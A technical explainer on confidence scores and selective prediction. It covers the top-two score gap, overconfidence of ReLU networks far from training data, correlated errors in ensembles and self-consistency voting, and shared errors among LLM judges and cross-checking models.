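The first part, b(x), is the same for all candidates in a given case, while r(d, x) depends on the candidate. Suppose one patient's two leading diseases score 12 and 11 and another's score 5 and 1. Every disease may score higher for the first patient simply because that patient has more recorded findings. The first patient has the higher top score, although the second has the clearer leader. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the top score removes b(x) and leaves r(d₁, x) − r(d₂, x), which is 1 for the first patient and 4 for the second.

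They tested the explanation on their own ranking program, which scores each disease by how many informative findings it shares with the patient. At 10% coverage on ultra-rare cases, the program was right in 45.8% of the cases picked by top score and 81.0% of those picked by gap. After they subtracted an estimate of b(x), accuracy on the cases picked by top score rose to 80.3%, nearly the same as for the gap. This is good evidence for the mechanism in one program, although the correction also needed a scaling constant that they chose after seeing the results. The accuracies may be too high, because the patient records and the disease profiles partly come from the same publications.

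The gap still depended on how much a clinic had recorded. Of the 217 sampled patients with one or two findings, none had a gap large enough for an endorsement, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen findings. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven.

### A clear leader when every candidate is wrong

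The subtraction that makes the gap useful also discards how high the scores are. Two cases with candidate scores (9, 4, 3) and (2, −3, −4) both have a top-two gap of 5, and the differences between their other candidates also match. But in the second case all the scores are low, perhaps because the right answer is missing and the top-scoring candidate is only the least bad of the rest.

Other ways of comparing the candidates' scores cannot recover this, because b(x) drops out of any weighted sum of the scores whose weights sum to zero. Examples include the top score minus the runner-up's and the top score minus the average of the others. The top score itself does contain b(x), but a low b(x) can mean either that no candidate fits or that the patient has few recorded findings. Telling these apart requires information from outside the comparison, such as a scale that means the same thing in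 every case.

The rare-disease records always include the right diagnosis among the candidates, so Jiang and colleagues turned to SciFact, where a program searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence on 300 claims. They measured how often a confidence score ranked a random claim whose first abstract was relevant above a random claim whose first abstract was not. The gap did this 83.6% of the time and the top score 76.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

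They then hid some of the abstracts, so that some claims had no relevant abstract left. The gap was the worst of three signals for telling whether any relevant abstract remained, scoring 64.7% to 69.6% depending on how many abstracts they hid. The other two scored 69.6% to 73.8%.

A similar split appeared when programs matched medical terms in a text to database entries. With one program, the gap was 5.4 points worse than the top score at detecting terms with no entry. With a second program, which counts matching words, the top score was not reliable either. Correcting it for how distinctive the term's words were, which depends on the term and not on the candidates, improved its performance by 10.9 points.

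### Why the choice of score needs labels

Since the gap helps in some systems and hurts in others, it would be convenient to find out which from a system's scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove that this is impossible with the following example. Let U and V be independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In every case the top score is U and the runner-up's score is U − V, so the gap is V. Now consider two possible worlds, and suppose that the system answers half of the cases in each:

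| World | The leader is right when | Accuracy if the gap picks the cases | Accuracy if the top score picks the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | V > ½ | 100% | 50% |
| Second | U > ½ | 50% | 100% |

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, and the top-scoring class is correct half the time in each. Any calculation from the scores alone therefore gives the same result in both, even though switching from the top score to the gap gains 50 points in one world and loses 50 in the other. The proof does not rule out methods that also use the inputs or the way the program computes its scores.

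The gap's advantage over the top score can depend on the unit used for the scores. LIRICAL, another diagnostic tool, reports the same ranking of diseases both as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. On the pairwise measure used for SciFact, the gap beat the top score by 5.6 points with likelihood ratios but lost by 28.1 points with probabilities. Converting between the two units keeps each patient's diseases in the same order, but changes the order of the patients when they are ranked by gap.

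Labels can settle which confidence score to use, but certainty takes many of them. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) considers networks whose predictions are fixed, so that the owner only has to choose a confidence score. One candidate is the difference between the top two softmax probabilities, which is not the same as the gap between raw scores. An image with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) ranks above one with (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) if confidence is measured by the highest probability, but below it if confidence is measured by this difference.

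Kuboyama compared three such scores in ten tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 10,000 images. Each score was best in at least one of the first four tests. Identifying the best score with certainty required labels for 68% to 91% of the images. Finding one within 0.0005 of the best, on an area measure similar to AURC, still required labels for 50% to 67%. Certainty about one fixed set of images is a strict standard, and a smaller random sample can reveal a large difference between scores. Even that may be hard for rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would require about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

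### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

All these scores can be high for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A linear classifier's score is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary. With the earlier weights of (3, 4), a point 2 units from the boundary has a score of 10 in absolute value, and a point 20 units away has a score of 100. The logistic formula turns a score of 10 into a probability of 0.99995, whether or not any training example was near that point.

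Neural networks with ReLU layers have the same fault. Along a ray from the origin, each ReLU switches on or off only a finite number of times. Beyond the last switch the whole network is linear, so label j has the score α_j t + β_j at distance t from the origin. If there are two labels, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 and constants of zero, the gap between their scores is 0.2t. The softmax probability of the leading label is then 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50, and it approaches 1 as t grows.

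The exception is a tie for the largest slope, which is rare. The earlier one-input network had such a tie, and its score stayed at 8 because its slopes cancelled exactly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) concludes that these networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that moving an image away from the data therefore cannot bring confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Confidence can still be high, and to reduce it, Hein and colleagues also train the network on inputs from outside the training data. No sample can cover everything outside the data, so the training searches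 around each of these inputs for the point where the network is most confident and penalises the confidence there. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data while leaving the test error about the same.

Tree ensembles fail differently, because their votes stay constant beyond the range of the training data. Each tree's thresholds lie within that range. If no training email had more than 20 links, an email with 21 links and an otherwise identical one with 20,000 get the same result on every test and reach the same leaves. Trees that are unanimous at the edge of the range therefore remain unanimous however far the input moves beyond it, so their agreement does not show that the input resembles the training data.

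Even moderate changes in the data weaken the ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared the selective accuracy of real classifiers with what a perfect ranking would achieve. The gap widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly. It also widened when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital not represented in its training data.

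### Looking at the features as well as the scores

Recent methods use the network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) notes that the highest softmax probability compresses all the features into one number. In one of the paper's networks, an image has 768 features, and small changes to them affect this number along only one direction. Changes along the other 767 directions have almost no effect on it, although they may show that the image is unusual.

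Distance to the training examples is a poor substitute for confidence, because an unusual image can be easy to classify and an ordinary one can be hard. In that network, ranking predictions by plain nearest-neighbour distance gave an AURC 27.1 percentage points above that of a perfect ranking, compared with 5.8 for softmax. Most of the variation in the features separates the labels, and softmax already uses that variation.

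Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest among the training examples that have the predicted label and that the network classified correctly. It converts this distance and the softmax probability to percentiles, then combines the percentiles using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

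Over five networks and 77 altered test sets each, CANARY did at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were negligible. It helped more where softmax ranked predictions less well. In EfficientNet-B4, it reduced the excess over a perfect order from 8.75 to 7.80 points, but in the network with 768 features, where softmax did better, only from 5.82 to 5.78. The comparison included 19 existing methods but not the top-two gap of raw scores, which had beaten softmax on ImageNet in the earlier tests, so it is unclear how much CANARY would improve on the gap.

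Shin and Kim also note that their method cannot flag an unfamiliar image that has features typical of a wrong label. Its softmax probability is high and it is close to the training examples with that label, so the combined score gives no warning.

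## When the voters make the same mistakes

People often take agreement among voters as a sign that a prediction is right, but the strength of that sign depends on how the voters' errors are related. The same voting margin can justify near certainty in one ensemble and much less confidence in another, even if all the voters are equally accurate.

Schapire and colleagues describe an artificial problem that shows this. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has seven coordinates, each also +1 or −1. Each coordinate equals the label with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Suppose each coordinate is a voter.

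### Seven independent voters

Suppose an input has four particular coordinates equal to +1 and the other three equal to −1. The probability of this pattern is 0.9⁴ × 0.1³ if the label is +1 and 0.9³ × 0.1⁴, one ninth as large, if the label is −1. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of +1, so the majority is right with probability 0.9.

The same calculation works for any number of independent voters with accuracy a. Each vote for a label multiplies its odds by a/(1 − a), and each vote against divides them by the same number, so

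log-odds = (votes for − votes against) × ln(a/(1 − a)).

| Vote | Voting margin | Vote share | Probability that the majority is right | How often the vote occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 5–2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.9986 | 12.4% |
| 6–1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.99998 | 37.2% |
| 7–0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9999998 | 47.8% |

The vote share is far below the probability that the majority is right in every row but the last. Overall, the majority is wrong on 0.27% of inputs, nearly always after a 4–3 vote.

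The formula depends on the lead in votes, which is the margin times the number of voters. A 51–50 vote is as reliable as a 4–3 vote because both have a lead of one, even though the margin of the 51–50 vote is only 0.01. A 40–30 vote has the same margin as a 4–3 vote, but its lead is ten, so the odds that the majority is right are about 3.5 billion to 1.

If the voters differ in accuracy, each contributes its own ln(a/(1 − a)). AdaBoost's vote weight, ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), is half of this. The formula also assumes the two labels are equally common. If only 1% of inputs had the label +1, the odds that a 4–3 vote for +1 was correct would be 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%.

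### Seven copies of one voter

If all seven voters copy the first coordinate, each is still right 90% of the time, but the vote share is always 1, much as Olson and Wyner found for highly correlated trees. The majority is wrong on 10% of inputs, so a 7–0 vote among these copies is exactly as reliable as a 4–3 vote among independent voters.

Real ensembles fall between these extremes. Schapire and colleagues tested bagging on this problem with a base algorithm that picks the coordinate that best predicts the training labels. If every voter had its own fresh training set, the voters would pick all seven coordinates equally often, and a large ensemble would reach the ideal error of about 0.3%. Bagging instead resampled one set of 500 examples, and its error was 5.6% after 200 rounds.

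In any one training set, some coordinates match the labels slightly better than others by chance, and bagging picks those much more often. If one coordinate gets more than half the votes, the ensemble always predicts what that coordinate predicts and is wrong 10% of the time. If three coordinates share the votes and none has half, the error is 2.8%. More rounds would not help much, because they only reproduce the same uneven shares more precisely.

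Boosting reached 0.6% on the same data. Its reweighting pushes each new voter towards a different coordinate from the previous voter's, so *Kernels and Ensembles* (2007) interprets the reweighting as a way to reduce the correlation between consecutive voters.

### Breiman's bound for random forests

Breiman proved a bound on a random forest's error that depends on only two numbers. The first is the strength s, which is the mean voting margin over new examples in a forest of infinitely many trees. The second is r, the mean correlation between two trees. With two labels, r measures how strongly the trees tend to be right and wrong on the same examples. If s is positive, the bound follows in three steps:

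1. A wrong prediction has a margin of zero or less, which is at least s below the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lies at least s from its mean is at most its variance divided by s². The error is therefore at most var(m)/s², where m is the margin.
2. The margin is the average of y h(x) over the trees h. The variance of an average is the mean covariance over all pairs of trees, and each covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. If r is the average correlation, weighted by those standard deviations, var(m) is at most r times the mean variance of a single tree.
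3. Since y h(x) is always +1 or −1, a tree whose own mean margin is s_h has a variance of 1 − s_h². Averaged over the trees, this is at most 1 − s².

Together these give

error ≤ r (1 − s²) / s².

Suppose s = 0.6, so that the trees are right 80% of the time on average, and r = 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 × 0.64/0.36, or about 0.18, which is only slightly below the trees' average error of 0.20.

The bound is loose mainly because Chebyshev's inequality allows for any distribution with the given mean and variance. The inequality also counts margins far above the mean, which are harmless. A one-sided version excludes those and lowers the bound to 15%. The margins reach this bound if 15% of them are zero or just below and the rest are about 0.71. If they were instead normally distributed with the same mean and variance, fewer than 1% would be negative.

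To check the bound, suppose each tree in a very large forest uses one of the seven coordinates, chosen at random. Two trees then share a coordinate one time in seven, so r = 1/7. With s = 0.8, the bound is 8%, while the actual error is 0.27%. If all trees use the same coordinate, r = 1 and the bound is 56%, while the actual error is 10%. The bound ranks the two forests correctly but is far too high for both. It can even exceed 100%. *Kernels and Ensembles* gives an example where s = 0.4, r = 0.5 and the bound is 262.5%.

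Breiman expected the bound to be loose and suggested using the ratio r/s² to guide design. Considering more features at each split raises both r and s, so the best number is a compromise. On a set of spam emails with 57 features, *Kernels and Ensembles* recommends considering between about three and ten.

### Repeated answers from one language model

A language model picks each piece of text at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different answers. In a method called self-consistency, the user samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. The samples are the voters, and the fraction that give the most frequent answer is the vote share.

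With more samples, the vote shares approach the model's probabilities of giving each answer. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that a voting method that keeps sampling until one answer has a clear enough lead can find the model's most probable answer with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided no other answer is equally probable. The theorem does not establish whether that answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them, it gives the right answer in 90% of samples, and on the other 20%, it gives the wrong answer in 90% of samples. A single sample is right 74% of the time. The table compares the actual reliability of a vote with the reliability given by the formula for independent voters of that accuracy.

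| Lead in votes | Formula for independent voters | Actual probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 80.0% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% |

The samples for any given question are independent draws, but they tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors are correlated across questions. A lead of three votes is almost always enough to identify the model's usual answer, and further votes add almost no information about whether that answer is right.

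Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (April 2025). They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The table shows the GPQA results, and its rows cover partly different questions.

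| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Every model had a lower error rate when agreement was high, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 52% to 48%. Its answers agreed with each other more often than any other model's, although it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Across all models and both tests, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59. For each model it was higher on AIME, where wrong answers can be spread over many more values.

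Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions and sampled again. The majority of GPT-4.1's samples chose the same option in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the majority of GPT-4.1 mini's did so on only 35%. Fifty samples drawn with one fixed order all share that influence, so drawing more cannot average it out. A few of the questions also appeared to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so not every confident error is the model's.

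### Stopping when the lead is large enough

A user who wants only the majority answer can often stop sampling early. The rule in *EMS* (2026) stops once the remaining votes cannot overturn the leading answer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) studies the earliest point at which the result of the full vote is settled, and shows that no rule based only on the answers so far can stop sooner and still guarantee the same result.

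A short calculation shows how much this saves. Let m be the difference between the model's probabilities of giving its two most frequent answers. After t samples the lead is about m t, and with a budget of B samples, B − t remain. The two are equal at

t = B/(1 + m).

With m = 0.6 and a budget of 50, sampling stops after about 31 answers. Even a model that always gives the same answer needs half the budget. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, *From Discovery to Decision* reports savings of up to 39.6% with the language model Llama-3-8B and 47.1% with the larger Llama-3-70B.

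Other rules stop sooner, at a small risk of a different result. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that a broad class of these rules must require a lead of at least two votes before stopping. Such a rule cannot stop after a single answer, where the lead is one, so it cannot stop at 2–1 or 3–2 either. *BARS* (2026) compares several rules, including one whose required lead grows with the square root of the number of votes.

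*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) stops at a fixed lead of k votes. If each step has two possible answers and a sample is right with probability a, the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k).

This is the same formula as for independent voters. With a = 0.9, a lead of five votes gives at least a 90% chance of completing a thousand steps without error, and a lead of eight gives at least the same chance for a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

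Sampling until one answer leads by a set number of votes works only if the right answer is the most frequent one at every step. If a single sample is right 40% of the time at some step, waiting for a lead of eight votes lowers the chance of getting that step right to 3.8%. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

Ding's data show the same distinction between finding the majority answer and finding the truth. In a simulation, stopping once the samples reached a consensus took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and left the majority answer's error rate unchanged at 60.3%. Agreement was a good guide to when to stop sampling, even though most of the majority answers were wrong.

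### Votes among different models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. Using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
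|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing weak voters with strong ones can therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

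*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports accuracy for each way the vote can split. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that 100 people chose most often. The last column is a prediction for judges that err independently but have the same error patterns on items of similar difficulty.

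| Vote | Voting margin if the majority is right | Items | Accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 0.78 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 0.56 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 0.33 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 0.11 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Larger margins generally went with higher accuracy, so the vote was useful for ranking the items. But a 7–2 vote, which independent judges would almost never get wrong, was wrong more than a third of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. Some of these cases are debatable, since 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most.

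Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. If k voters have an average pairwise correlation r, their average varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent voters. With k = 9 and r = 0.391 this is 2.18. However many similar judges join, it cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. As a rough check, take two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy of 67.5%, whose errors split evenly between the two wrong labels. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time, close to the 90.9% for the unanimous panel.

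Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the overlap. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Combining models can still help when they are about equally good. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from one model, and combining different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, a majority vote of three scored on average 10 points below its best member on a hard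 test and 2 points below on an easier one.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

Even if we know how often each voter errs and how every pair of errors is correlated, we may not know how likely a unanimous vote is to be correct. In the three cases below, three voters choose between two labels. Each voter is wrong half the time, and any two voters err independently.

| How the third voter errs | Unanimous votes | 2–1 votes | Accuracy of the majority |
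|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the other two together | right half the time | right half the time | 50% |
| Only when the first two disagree | always right | always wrong | 25% |
| Only when the first two agree | always wrong | always right | 75% |

Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. That rate limits the accuracy of every method that picks one of the models' answers, including any vote. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

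The question format also mattered. When Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions without the answer options, all the models failed on ten. With the options, they never all failed on the same question. One lucky guess among four options can prevent a joint failure, so multiple-choice tests can hide how much the models' gaps in knowledge overlap.

Shared failures can make a unanimous vote less reliable than a nearly unanimous one. If something makes all seven coordinates in the earlier example wrong together on 1% of inputs, a 7–0 vote is right 97.9% of the time, while a 6–1 vote is still right 99.998% of the time, because one dissenting vote rules out the shared failure. In Kohli's panel, however, unanimous votes were the most accurate.

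### Finding shared errors without labels

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another, because the check finds nothing if both are wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

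p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 10% error rate, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 4.6% of the time when the error correlation ρ is 0.4. Lower individual error rates reduce both figures, so a more accurate second model can be a better check than a less similar one. In tests with 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

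Contradictions can reveal some shared errors that agreement alone cannot. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. Counting such cases gives a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. This limit can be far too low because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and in agreement, just as they would be if both models were correct.
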